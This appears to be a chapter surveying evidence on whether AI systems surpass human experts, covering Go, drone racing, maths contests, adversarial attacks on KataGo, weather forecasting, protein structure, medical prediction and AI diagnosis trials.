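Tension in professional Go games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, rose after 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled at a higher level than before. Since 2016, professionals' games have been close in tension to those of Leela Zero, a program that learned by self-play. Cerioli and colleagues attribute the change to professionals learning from AI. The peak came just after AlphaGo's win, which fits that explanation well. But when the rise began in 2008, the best programs were only as good as strong amateurs, so it is hard to see why professionals would have copied them.

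More tension doesn't mean better play. Beginners' games have even more of it, because beginners crowd their stones into local fights. In balanced positions, human players' error rate still climbs through the late middlegame as fights accumulate, while the programs in the study kept theirs low. However, Dharna and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which human play improved after AlphaGo. If so, the human standard that AI must surpass is rising, and in Go the best experts have now had ten years to learn from machines.

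### Drones and table tennis

A simulator can reproduce Go or poker exactly, but not drone racing. For years, autonomous drones were much slower than human pilots. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top speed in one series of research contests was 0.6 metres per second in 2016 and 2.5 in 2019. The winner of a 2019 contest with more prize money reached 9.2 metres per second, but human pilots were still faster.

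In 2022, a drone called Swift became the first to beat champion-level pilots in head-to-head races. It won several heats on an indoor track and set the fastest time. However, its developers had trained part of its perception using a motion-tracking system, which records a drone's position from outside.

A contest in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 was a stricter test because independent organisers ran it. They supplied the drones, chose the track and banned outside tracking, so each AI drone had to find its way with one camera and its motion sensors. A race was two laps through 11 gates, each with an opening 1.5 metres wide. The best AI drones met the best human pilots in a knockout tournament, and a drone from Delft University of Technology won it by beating three human world champions in turn. The results of seven heats, in seconds, were:

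| Heat | AI drone | Human pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter-final | Delft, 17.18 | Vicent, no time |
| Quarter-final | KAIST, no time | Killian, 24.07 |
| Quarter-final | Fly for Future, no time | Yuki, 23.06 |
| Semi-final | Delft, 16.59 | Killian, no time |
| Semi-final | PlatonAir, no time | Yuki, 20.74 |
| Runners-up | PlatonAir, 19.14 | Killian, 19.71 |
| Final | Delft, no time | Yuki, no time |

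Even the Delft drone's slower time was 2.5 seconds faster than the fastest human time in these heats. But three other AI drones each lost a heat to a human without recording a time, so the contest shows only what the best system could do. The final is also poor evidence about speed because neither finalist recorded a time.

The Delft team trained the network that flies the drone by reinforcement learning in a simulator. If every simulated flight had used the same motor power and air resistance, the network could have learned timings that worked only for those values. A real motor 10% weaker than the simulated one might then have sent the drone into a gate. The team therefore changed the values from flight to flight. For most of its networks, most values varied by 40–50% around the best estimate. If $\xi$ is one set of values and $R(\theta,\xi)$ is the reward that a network with parameters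 $\theta$ earns under them, training raises the average

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[R(\theta,\xi)\big].$$

To do well on this average, a network has to correct its course when the drone drifts wide, whatever the cause, rather than fit one particular drone. Those corrections also work on a real drone whose exact values nobody knows. The drone finished the fastest lap even though the measured forces and motor speeds differed substantially from the team's best estimates, at times by more than 30%.

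Varied practice makes a network slower, because it must leave more room at each gate to cope with a weak motor. In the team's flights, the faster networks were less reliable. The most reliable one succeeded in 88.4% of 43 real flights and took about 23 seconds to complete the track. The simulator predicted real completion times well but not crashes, because it didn't accurately model errors in the drone's vision, the kind of omission that Sutton and Javed warned about.

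No pilot had to show the network how to fly, but engineers built the simulator, wrote the rewards, trained new networks during the event and chose which one to fly in each heat. When a crash tilted the camera slightly on its flexible mount, the team flew a safer network round the track and used the images of the gates to work out the camera's new angle.

The win was also narrow in scope. In a separate race between four AI drones flying together, the Delft drone came third because it had no way to avoid collisions. Car racing has been harder still. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) reports that at the first event of a sister competition, in 2024, the best autonomous racing car was 10 seconds slower than the professional driver Daniil Kvyat, and that lap times improved drastically in the second season.

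Earlier table tennis robots had competed at the level of human amateurs, according to *HITTER* (2025). Mukai, Adodin and colleagues (2026) report in *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* that their robot, Ace, has beaten several professionals. Ace also learned in a simulator. The team measured how each of the robot's eight joints responds, including the delays, and built those measurements into the simulation. This makes practice more realistic, and developers can combine it with the Delft team's method, which makes practice more varied.

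Beating several professionals is easier than beating the world's best player. A robot's win over a human at table tennis also depends on its speed and strength, not only its skill. Mukai and colleagues studied the movements of elite players to decide how fast and strong their robot had to be, then built an arm that can repeat a full swing every 0.8 seconds and move the racket at 22 metres per second.

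### Mathematics and programming contests

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, contestants, who must be under 20, have two sessions of four and a half hours to write proofs for six problems. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems, including AlphaProof, solved four problems but took two to three days. In 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five.

The ICPC is a programming contest for university students in teams of three. OpenAI says its system solved all 12 problems at the 2025 world finals, where the best human team solved 11.

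In 2026, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores at the olympiad. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks. After the students had finished, companies received the problems and had to submit answers within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said it had allowed no human help and that the organisers graded the answers. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) says that both systems were officially graded, but in The Straits Times' account only Xiaohongshu claims official grading.

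| Contest | System | Score | Who graded or reported it | Best human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad 2025 | Google DeepMind | 35 of 42 | Organisers confirmed it | 42 (five people) |
| Olympiad 2025 | OpenAI | 35 of 42 | Former medallists graded it for OpenAI | 42 (five people) |
| ICPC 2025 | OpenAI | 12 of 12 | OpenAI reported it | 11 (best team) |
| Olympiad 2026 | Xiaohongshu | 42 of 42 | Company says the organisers graded it | 42 (seven people) |
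| Olympiad 2026 | Huawei | 42 of 42 | Company announced it | 42 (seven people) |
| Olympiad 2026 | Four other systems | 42 of 42 | AI graders in an investor's own test | 42 (seven people) |

The last row comes from Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, who gave the problems to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. According to Jurnalul, AI agents based on Anthropic's model Claude did the grading. These scores are the weakest evidence in the table, though they fit the general trend.

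Even if every score is right, the 2026 systems only tied with the best students. The maximum score is 42, so the olympiad can no longer measure how far ahead a system is. The students also aren't the world's best mathematicians. At ICPC, the system beat the best team by only one problem. Three people sharing one computer for five hours also can't test thousands of programs at once.

Neither contest tests breadth much. Olympiad problems need ingenuity but only school-level knowledge, and a good contestant prepares for every topic. The systems therefore caught up with little help from the advantage they would have in a field too large for one person. The contests also differ from research because someone has already solved every problem.

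### How people beat superhuman Go programs

KataGo is much stronger than the best human Go players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program that beat KataGo in 97% of games but that human amateurs could easily beat.

The new program, called the adversary, practised against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of a copy of itself, and it learned only from its own moves. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

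The first adversary exploited the way a game of Go ends. The game ends when both players pass, and under the scoring rules KataGo had trained on, a few stray enemy stones can stop a player from scoring an area. The adversary left such stones behind, KataGo passed too early, and the adversary passed too and won. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

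The researchers repeated the training against the corrected KataGo, and the second adversary found a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling the last empty point next to it. The adversary led KataGo to build a ring-shaped group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. For most of the game KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

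Longer search made KataGo less vulnerable, but the adversary still won most games. It won 97% of games when KataGo searched about 4,000 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary won 72% of 50 games.

The usual rating system can't describe these results. Elo ratings give each player one number, and a lead of $d$ points means winning a share

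$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

of games. By that formula, the adversary should be about 600 points above KataGo. KataGo is far above professionals, and professionals are far above the amateurs who beat the adversary, so the adversary would have to be both above and below everyone else. A rating describes average results against ordinary opponents. If $w(o)$ is the chance of beating opponent $o$, it reflects something like

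$$\mathbb{E}_{o}[w(o)], \quad\text{while the worst case is}\quad \min_{o}\, w(o).$$

KataGo's first number is close to 1 against people playing normally, and its second is 0.03 or less. KataGo plays better than a champion in almost every game, but in ring positions it makes mistakes that a human beginner can learn to avoid.

People can use the trick without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player who co-wrote the paper, learned it by studying the adversary's games. He then won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. Other players repeated the trick against KataGo and four other strong programs. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for years before the researchers published the trick, and as far as Wang and colleagues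 know, nobody had exploited the weakness.

### Attempts to fix the weakness

KataGo's developer began starting a small share of the program's practice games from ring positions, 0.08% at first. In May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against KataGo. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of games.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. For the first of the other two, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. For the second, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, a design that looks at the whole board at once, in case the old design caused the error. The table shows how often newly trained adversaries won.

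| Defence | Positions searched per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, but none of them stopped attacks entirely. After the nine rounds, KataGo beat all but the last of the adversaries it had trained with. A different adversary, trained from an early starting point with less than 5% of the computing power used for the defended program, still won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. It won only 4% when KataGo searched 4,096.

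The adversaries kept finding new versions of the ring, with a different size or different stones inside it. A person who can defend against one version can defend against the others, but the programs apparently learned each one separately. One adversary also found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones and the rules then forbid it to take back the one it needs. That adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo, set to examine 512 positions per move.

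Since the new type of network had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. A program that practises only against copies of itself never faces an opponent that exploits a mistake they all share. In theory, an idealised form of self-play ends in a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real training stops well short of that.

The attackers did have advantages that a champion in a match doesn't. They could play as many games as they liked against a copy of KataGo that never learned from its defeats, and look up what its network would do in any position. A human champion who lost to the ring trick would probably lose to it only once or twice. The results therefore don't cast doubt on AlphaGo's win over Lee, but they show that a short match reveals little about a system's worst mistakes.

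Other training methods may work better. Wang and colleagues mention counterfactual regret minimisation, the method behind Libratus. The program plays many rounds and keeps a running total for each option of how much more it would have won by choosing it. This total is the option's regret, $R(a)$. The program then chooses each option with probability

$$\sigma(a) = \frac{\max(R(a),0)}{\sum_b \max(R(b),0)}.$$

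If the totals for folding, calling and raising are 0, 10 and 30, the program next calls 25% of the time and raises 75%. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of these strategies approaches one that no opponent can exploit. The method is hard to apply to a game with as many positions as Go, although related methods have worked in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and far more possible games than Go.

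## Tests against recorded outcomes

People can practise for decades without becoming much more accurate in fields where feedback is slow, incomplete and noisy. A Go player finds out within hours whether a plan worked, but a parole board may wait years to find out whether a prisoner it released will commit another crime, and it never finds out whether the prisoners it didn't release would have. Even the outcomes it sees don't reliably show whether its judgement was right, because some low-risk prisoners reoffend and many high-risk ones don't.

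Suppose a symptom raises a patient's chance of returning to hospital from 20% to 30%. By the usual statistical standards, an 80% chance of detecting the difference takes about

$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.2\times0.8+0.3\times0.7)}{(0.3-0.2)^2} \approx 290$$

patients with the symptom and as many without it. A doctor who learned the outcome of one such patient a week would need 11 years to see all 580, and that would settle the question for only one symptom. A program can learn from half a million hospital records at once. It can't create more of them, as a Go program can create more games, but no expert has to say what the right answers were.

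To test a model on outcome data, researchers train it on some records and withhold others. The model predicts the outcomes in the withheld records, and the researchers compare its errors with those of experts, or of the best method experts have built. Ideally, the withheld records are later than the others and come from different people or places. If one patient's scans end up in both groups, the model may recognise the patient instead of the disease.

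### Clinicians against formulas

Psychologists ran such comparisons long before neural networks were useful. Paul Meehl's book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared two ways of making predictions from information such as test scores and criminal records. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the information in their head, while in statistical prediction, a formula fitted to past cases adds it up with fixed weights. Meehl found 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly he counted. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

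*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially more accurate in 33–47% of the studies and experts in 6–16%. Meehl, in a preface quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, put the share of studies that favoured clinicians at no more than 5%.

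The studies that the clinicians won had no obvious common feature. Grove and Meehl suspected that the wins came from a mixture of chance and the extra information that clinicians often had. But clinicians did relatively worse when they could draw on interviews, so extra information didn't always help.

Formulas have an advantage partly because they give the same answer to the same case every time, whereas an expert may not. This consistency removes random mistakes, as voting did for the chess players discussed earlier. Experience did little to close the gap between experts and formulas, but the studies mostly tested working practitioners and didn't seek out the best expert in each field.

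Formulas have done less well at diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that such rules were rarely better than doctors' judgement. No comparison found a rule that both missed a smaller share of diagnoses and cleared more people of the disease than doctors did. One likely reason is that a doctor can examine the patient, while a rule uses only a few recorded signs.

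### Weather forecasting

The formulas in those studies combined a few numbers that people had chosen. Neural networks can learn from far more detailed measurements. Weather forecasting is a good test of this because the outcome is known within days.

To surpass human experts at weather forecasting, AI must beat numerical weather prediction, in which a supercomputer divides the atmosphere into cells and uses the laws of physics to calculate how the air in each will move, warm and cool. A leading system of this kind is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The IFS is the product of decades of work by a large institution, and no individual forecaster could match it by hand.

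Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics model to fill the gaps between them. The AI model takes the state of the atmosphere at one time and learns to predict its state some hours later. Nobody labels the examples, but the data depends on satellites, weather stations and the kind of physics model the AI is meant to beat. Most AI weather models still need a physics-based system to work out the starting conditions for each forecast, as Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*.

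ECMWF now runs AI models alongside its physics model. According to ECMWF's *Newsletter #187*, a version that produces a single forecast went into operation on 25 February 2025, and an ensemble version followed on 1 July. An ensemble is a set of slightly different forecasts whose spread indicates how uncertain the weather is. ECMWF's *Newsletter #184* reports that the AI ensemble produces 51 forecasts at a time and beats the physics ensemble on many measures, by up to 20% for some. Its resolution is coarser, at 31 kilometres compared with 9 for the physics ensemble. It runs in less than a minute on a single graphics processor, according to ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*.

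ECMWF's *Newsletter #185* reports that the AI ensemble is less accurate than the physics ensemble high in the atmosphere, for example in forecasting temperature at the height where the pressure is a tenth of that at sea level. In the first days of a forecast, the AI ensemble can also look worse when compared with the physics system's own reconstruction of the weather, but not when compared with readings from weather stations and balloons. A second version of the AI models also forecasts waves and snow cover, and ECMWF says that the single-forecast model in this version predicts waves several days ahead substantially better than the newest physics model.

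### Weather beyond the training data

A model trained on past weather might fail when conditions are unlike any it was trained on. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with weather from 2020 that broke local monthly records. The record to beat was the highest or lowest value for that place and month from 1979 to 2017, the period on which the AI models had trained. The test contained 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, many of them set at neighbouring places during the same heatwave or storm.

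Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, ECMWF's most detailed single physics forecast. Over the whole year, the AI models mostly had smaller errors. For record-breaking weather, HRES did better at almost every lead time, especially in the first five days. The AI models predicted too few records, and their forecasts fell further short when records were broken by larger margins, as though each place had a soft upper limit. The researchers concluded that the models have a structural problem with conditions outside their training data.

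There is another explanation, because the two kinds of forecast aim at different things. The AI models trained to minimise their average error, which rewards caution. Suppose the temperature on some date varies around its normal value with a standard deviation of 5 °C, and a physics forecast has random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 °C. If $H$ is how far above normal the physics forecast is, the forecast with the smallest average squared error is

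$$M = \frac{5^2}{5^2+2.5^2}\,H = 0.8\,H.$$

| | Typical error on all days | Typical error on days 15 °C above normal |
|---|---|---|
| Physics forecast $H$ | 2.5 °C | 2.5 °C |
| Cautious forecast $M$ | 2.2 °C | 3.6 °C |

The cautious forecast is better overall but worse on extreme days. On average, it is too low by 3 °C on days 15 °C above normal and by 4 °C on days 20 °C above normal. The shortfall grows as days get hotter, even though the forecast makes the best possible use of its information. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Beyond the record*.

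Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. Selecting only days when a record occurred favours a model that predicts too many records, so they also selected days when the forecast exceeded the record, and HRES still did better. Other researchers reached different conclusions from similar forecasts. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) found that physics models tend to do better on records that occurred, while AI models tend to do better when false alarms count for more than misses. Their forecasts contained similar amounts of information. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) found that GraphCast and Fuxi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings.

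Ensembles allow a fairer comparison, because both sides then give probabilities. If 15 of 50 forecasts exceed the record, the probability of a new record is 30%. The Brier score measures the error of such probabilities as the average of

$$(p - o)^2,$$

where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the record falls and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 when the record falls and 0.09 when it doesn't, so both misses and false alarms count.

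Wessel and colleagues used this and similar scores to compare two AI ensembles with the IFS ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. They also included a version of the IFS ensemble that they had corrected statistically, as weather services normally do before issuing a forecast. The first two columns of figures show the improvement over the uncorrected IFS three days ahead. The last column shows how many heat records were hotter than every forecast in the ensemble, across all the forecast ranges tested.

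| Ensemble | All temperatures | Whether a heat record falls | Heat records above every forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS | – | – | 39–45% |
| IFS, corrected | 14% | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 17% | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 25% | 24% | 9–17% |

After the correction, the IFS missed far fewer records, but partly because it predicted too many. Records occurred only 72% as often as the corrected ensemble predicted, and about 97% as often as WeatherNext 2 predicted.

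Wessel and colleagues counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded everything from 1979 to 2017. WeatherNext 2's archived forecasts for 2022 come from a model trained on data up to 2021, so some of these records may not have been new to it. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this problem by using records from 1979 to 2021. They measured how far each new extreme went beyond the old record,

$$d = \frac{x - r}{s},$$

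where $x$ is the new value, $r$ is the old record and $s$ is how much the monthly extreme usually varies from year to year at that place. Four AI ensembles beat the IFS ensemble on heat and cold at almost every depth $d$ and every range from two to ten days. For heat, the lead grew with depth, partly because the IFS predicted deep records too often. For wind, it shrank for deeper records and longer ranges.

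Both comparisons cover one year, and ECMWF has since improved its physics model. *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) reports a 10% reduction in the ensemble's errors for temperature and wind near the ground. Still, the comparisons weaken a conclusion from Sebastian Engelke, one of Zhang's co-authors. He said in KIT's *Press Release 040/2026* (2026) that physics models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events. Physics World reports that his team is now testing AI ensembles too.

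### Protein structures

Forecasters can test a weather model on next week's weather, but a protein's structure does not change, so a fair test of a model that predicts structures needs ones that nobody has published. CASP, the contest where AlphaFold became known, gets them from laboratories that have just determined a structure or are about to. The laboratories release each protein's amino acid sequence but withhold its structure until the teams have submitted their predictions.

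One of the main scores is the share of amino acids that a prediction puts close to their true positions, averaged over four distances:

$$\text{GDT} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4},$$

where $P_1$ is the percentage within 1 ångström, $P_2$ the percentage within 2, and so on. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of a carbon atom. At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 out of 100. Its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best method.

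Teams in the contest can enter an automatic server, which has about three days per protein, or compete in the "human" category, where they have about three weeks and can adjust their predictions by hand. AlphaFold entered the human category, so it beat teams of specialists with their own software, which is much harder than beating an unaided individual. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report in *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* that AlphaFold's team intervened by hand on some proteins and later improved the system until it did equally well without intervention.

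AlphaFold detects patterns that a person would struggle to see. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes along with a mutation in the other across related species. AlphaFold can find such pairs by comparing thousands of related sequences. These patterns came from evolution, and no biologist had to mark which pairs mattered.

AlphaFold still depended on protein structures that people had slowly worked out in the laboratory. Its developers trained an early version on those structures, then used it to predict the shapes of about 350,000 other sequences. They trained the final version on the laboratory structures and the early version's most confident predictions.

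### What doctors can't see in a scan

Some medical data contains facts that specialists didn't know were there. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, trained a network on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. The labels were facts from the patients' records, such as age, sex and blood pressure. On new patients, the network's age estimates were off by about 3.3 years on average. Given photographs from a randomly chosen man and woman, it could tell which was which 97% of the time. Eye specialists knew of no way to tell a patient's sex from such a photograph.

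The same approach works on electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Doctors normally need an ultrasound scan to measure how much blood the heart pumps with each beat. Attia, Kapa and colleagues (2019), in *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram*, trained a network on electrocardiograms paired with ultrasound results from 44,959 patients and tested it on 52,870 others. It identified 86% of the patients with a weak heart and cleared 86% of the rest. If 80 of 1,000 patients had a weak heart, the network would find 69 of them and wrongly flag about 130 others. It would therefore be more useful for choosing whom to scan than for making a diagnosis.

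Among patients with a normal ultrasound, those the network flagged were about four times more likely than the others to develop a weak heart later. Some of its apparent false alarms may have reflected early disease that a cardiologist's labels would have left out.

A network can also find signals that have nothing to do with the body. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained networks on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the X-rays from the first system and 1% of those from the second. A network could tell which system an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. Using only the hospital system, a program that rated patients from the first as more likely to have pneumonia would rank a patient with pneumonia above one without it about 86% of the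 time.

The network trained on both systems scored 93% by this measure on new X-rays from those systems, but only 82% at a third hospital system. The labels came from radiologists' reports, but using laboratory tests instead wouldn't have removed the clue. Testing the network on withheld patients from the same hospitals wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because the clue works equally well for them.

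Outcomes can mislead even when the measurements are perfect, because they depend on what doctors did. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model that learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthma patients in the records did die of pneumonia less often, because hospitals gave them more intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have sent home the patients who most needed treatment, a mistake an experienced doctor would be unlikely to make.

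### Predicting the next word

Text can also serve as outcome data, since the correct prediction of what a person wrote next is what they actually wrote. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had 60 people and several language models predict random web text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The people were right 29% of the time, and GPT-3 was right 56% of the time. Even the smallest model, with 125 million parameters, beat every person.

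Practice didn't help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%. The odd way models divide up words put people at a disadvantage, and the gap became considerably smaller when the researchers counted only whole words.

Because models learn to give every token a probability and not just to pick one, a second experiment measured perplexity, which is

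$$2^{L}, \qquad L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log_2 p(x_t),$$

where $p(x_t)$ is the probability given to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means being as uncertain, on average, as if there were ten equally likely tokens. Nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities, so the researchers showed 54 people pairs of tokens, asked how likely each was to be the real one, and estimated perplexity from the answers. People did worse than a small version of GPT-2 by this measure. Shlegeris and colleagues warn that part of the difference probably comes from people's difficulty with probabilities, and some participants found the scoring hard to understand.

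The participants were staff and advisers of the researchers' laboratory and members of a Facebook group, so they were ordinary people doing a task that has no experts. Shlegeris and colleagues also cite an experiment that combined 50 people's guesses. The group got 28% of the words in a podcast right, against 36% for GPT-2, an old model.

Some of the models' lead over people in predicting the next token comes from their broader knowledge. Web text jumps between subjects, and *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) notes that models can store more general knowledge than people. It adds that a model can beat people at this task and still be poor at planning. GPT-2 was a much worse writer than most of the people it beat at prediction. A writer needs only one good continuation, whereas a predictor has to estimate how likely every continuation is.

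### Brahe's journal and Newton's laws

Training on text that records something in the world can reward a model for learning more than the author knew, as in the earlier example of Tycho Brahe's journal. Mars usually drifts one way against the stars but sometimes reverses for a while. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that training would favour a model that could predict when Mars would reverse, even if the model had seen only texts written up to 1601.

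The argument doesn't establish what the model would learn, since a planet's position can be predicted in more than one way. Johannes Kepler used Brahe's observations to find that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and his law also applies to falling apples and tides.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws. They trained a 109-million-parameter network, built like a language model, to predict each planet's next position. It did so almost perfectly, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. They then gave the network some examples of the force on a planet and trained it to predict the rest. This should have been easy if it had learned Newton's law of gravity, because the force follows directly from the masses and the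 distance between them.

The predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that described them, they found a different one for each of five sets of solar systems. One was

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)),$$

which doesn't contain the distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate word, so the network started training with no information about which positions were close together. It learned this only partly, and without accurate distances it couldn't work out a force that depends on distance.

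Liu and colleagues gave a network the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead. At first its small errors built up until planets fell into the sun or flew away, so the researchers added random noise to the positions during training, which taught it to recover from errors. The network then learned Kepler's solution. When it was given 100 past positions, they could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly, but the force only roughly.

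They obtained Newton's solution by letting the network see only the last two positions. For a short time step $\Delta t$, those are enough to calculate the next one:

$$\vec r(t+\Delta t) \approx 2\vec r(t) - \vec r(t-\Delta t) - \frac{GM\,\vec r(t)}{\|\vec r(t)\|^3}\,\Delta t^2.$$

The last term is the effect of gravity. Two points are too few to fit an ellipse reliably, so the network had to represent the gravitational force, and the researchers could now read that force from the network almost perfectly.

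The network that fitted ellipses made the better predictions, because using many past positions made it less sensitive to noise. This is a problem for the stronger form of the Brahe argument, since training that rewarded only accuracy would have favoured Kepler's method over Newton's. Liu and colleagues got Newton's method by imposing a limit they chose because they already knew the physics. They also knew which quantity to look for inside the network, whose output did not include a law.

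The weaker claim, that a model can predict well without understanding why, still holds. Vafa's network predicted orbits extremely well without learning the right law. A model could likewise predict the position of Mars better than Brahe, or identify a patient's sex from an eye photograph, without being able to explain how. Knowing the law matters when conditions change. If another star passed close to a solar system, the planets' old ellipses would no longer apply, but a model that had learned the law of gravity could add the new star's pull.

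## Trials in fields wider than one specialty

Medicine is a natural test of the breadth condition because nobody can master all of it. Doctors become generalists, who know something about most diseases, or specialists, who know one field in depth. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) suggest that language models combine a generalist's range with a specialist's depth, and that this is why they beat individual doctors at difficult diagnoses.

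A system could also beat a doctor because it orders more tests, reasons more carefully or is better suited to a trial conducted in writing. A hospital can match a system's range by putting several specialists on one case. It therefore matters which doctors took part in each trial, what they could look up, and whether the cases needed more than one specialty.

Language models can question a patient and choose tests, whereas the statistical formulas discussed earlier worked from a few recorded signs. Researchers can therefore compare language models with doctors on much more of the work of diagnosis.

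### Hard cases, one question at a time

Nori and colleagues at Microsoft used 304 consecutive cases that the New England Journal of Medicine had published for teaching between 2017 and 2025. The diagnoses ranged from Covid-19 pneumonia to a newborn's low blood sugar caused by a rare tumour. The model received two or three sentences about each case, whereas most earlier tests provided a summary with all the findings. One case began with a 52-year-old man in an Argentine hospital who had a fever, failing lungs and cloudy patches on his scans.

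From there, the doctor or AI system could ask questions, order tests or commit to a single final diagnosis. A separate language model, the gatekeeper, held the full case file and released only the findings requested. At first it answered "not available" when a test wasn't in the file, but this revealed that the original doctors hadn't thought the test worth doing. The researchers therefore had it invent a result that fitted the rest of the case. Doctors reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's answers, flagged eight as possible problems and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

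Another model graded each final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or more counted as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the same as with the right diagnosis. Doctors also graded 112 of the diagnoses. They disagreed with the model about five, and in four of those they thought it had graded too strictly.

The researchers also added up what each investigation would cost, using an American price list for tests and $300 for each visit to a doctor. Without this measure, a system that ordered every available scan would look better than it should.

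Their own system, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), simulates a panel of doctors. A single language model plays five parts:

- one keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases;
- one picks the tests that best distinguish between them;
- one argues against the current favourite;
- one looks for cheaper tests;
- one checks that the requests are valid and consistent.

These five roles divide the work by task, not by medical fields such as dermatology or cardiology. They have the same knowledge because one model plays them all. The simulated panel therefore organises one model's reasoning, but it lacks the main advantage of a real panel, whose members know different things.

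Dividing the work among roles can still help. One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the five roles, suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431. The simulated panel considered poisons within the hospital from the start, asked the patient about hand sanitiser before ordering anything, and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

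| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of investigation |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors, average | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 as a simulated panel, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 as a simulated panel, without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several simulated panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

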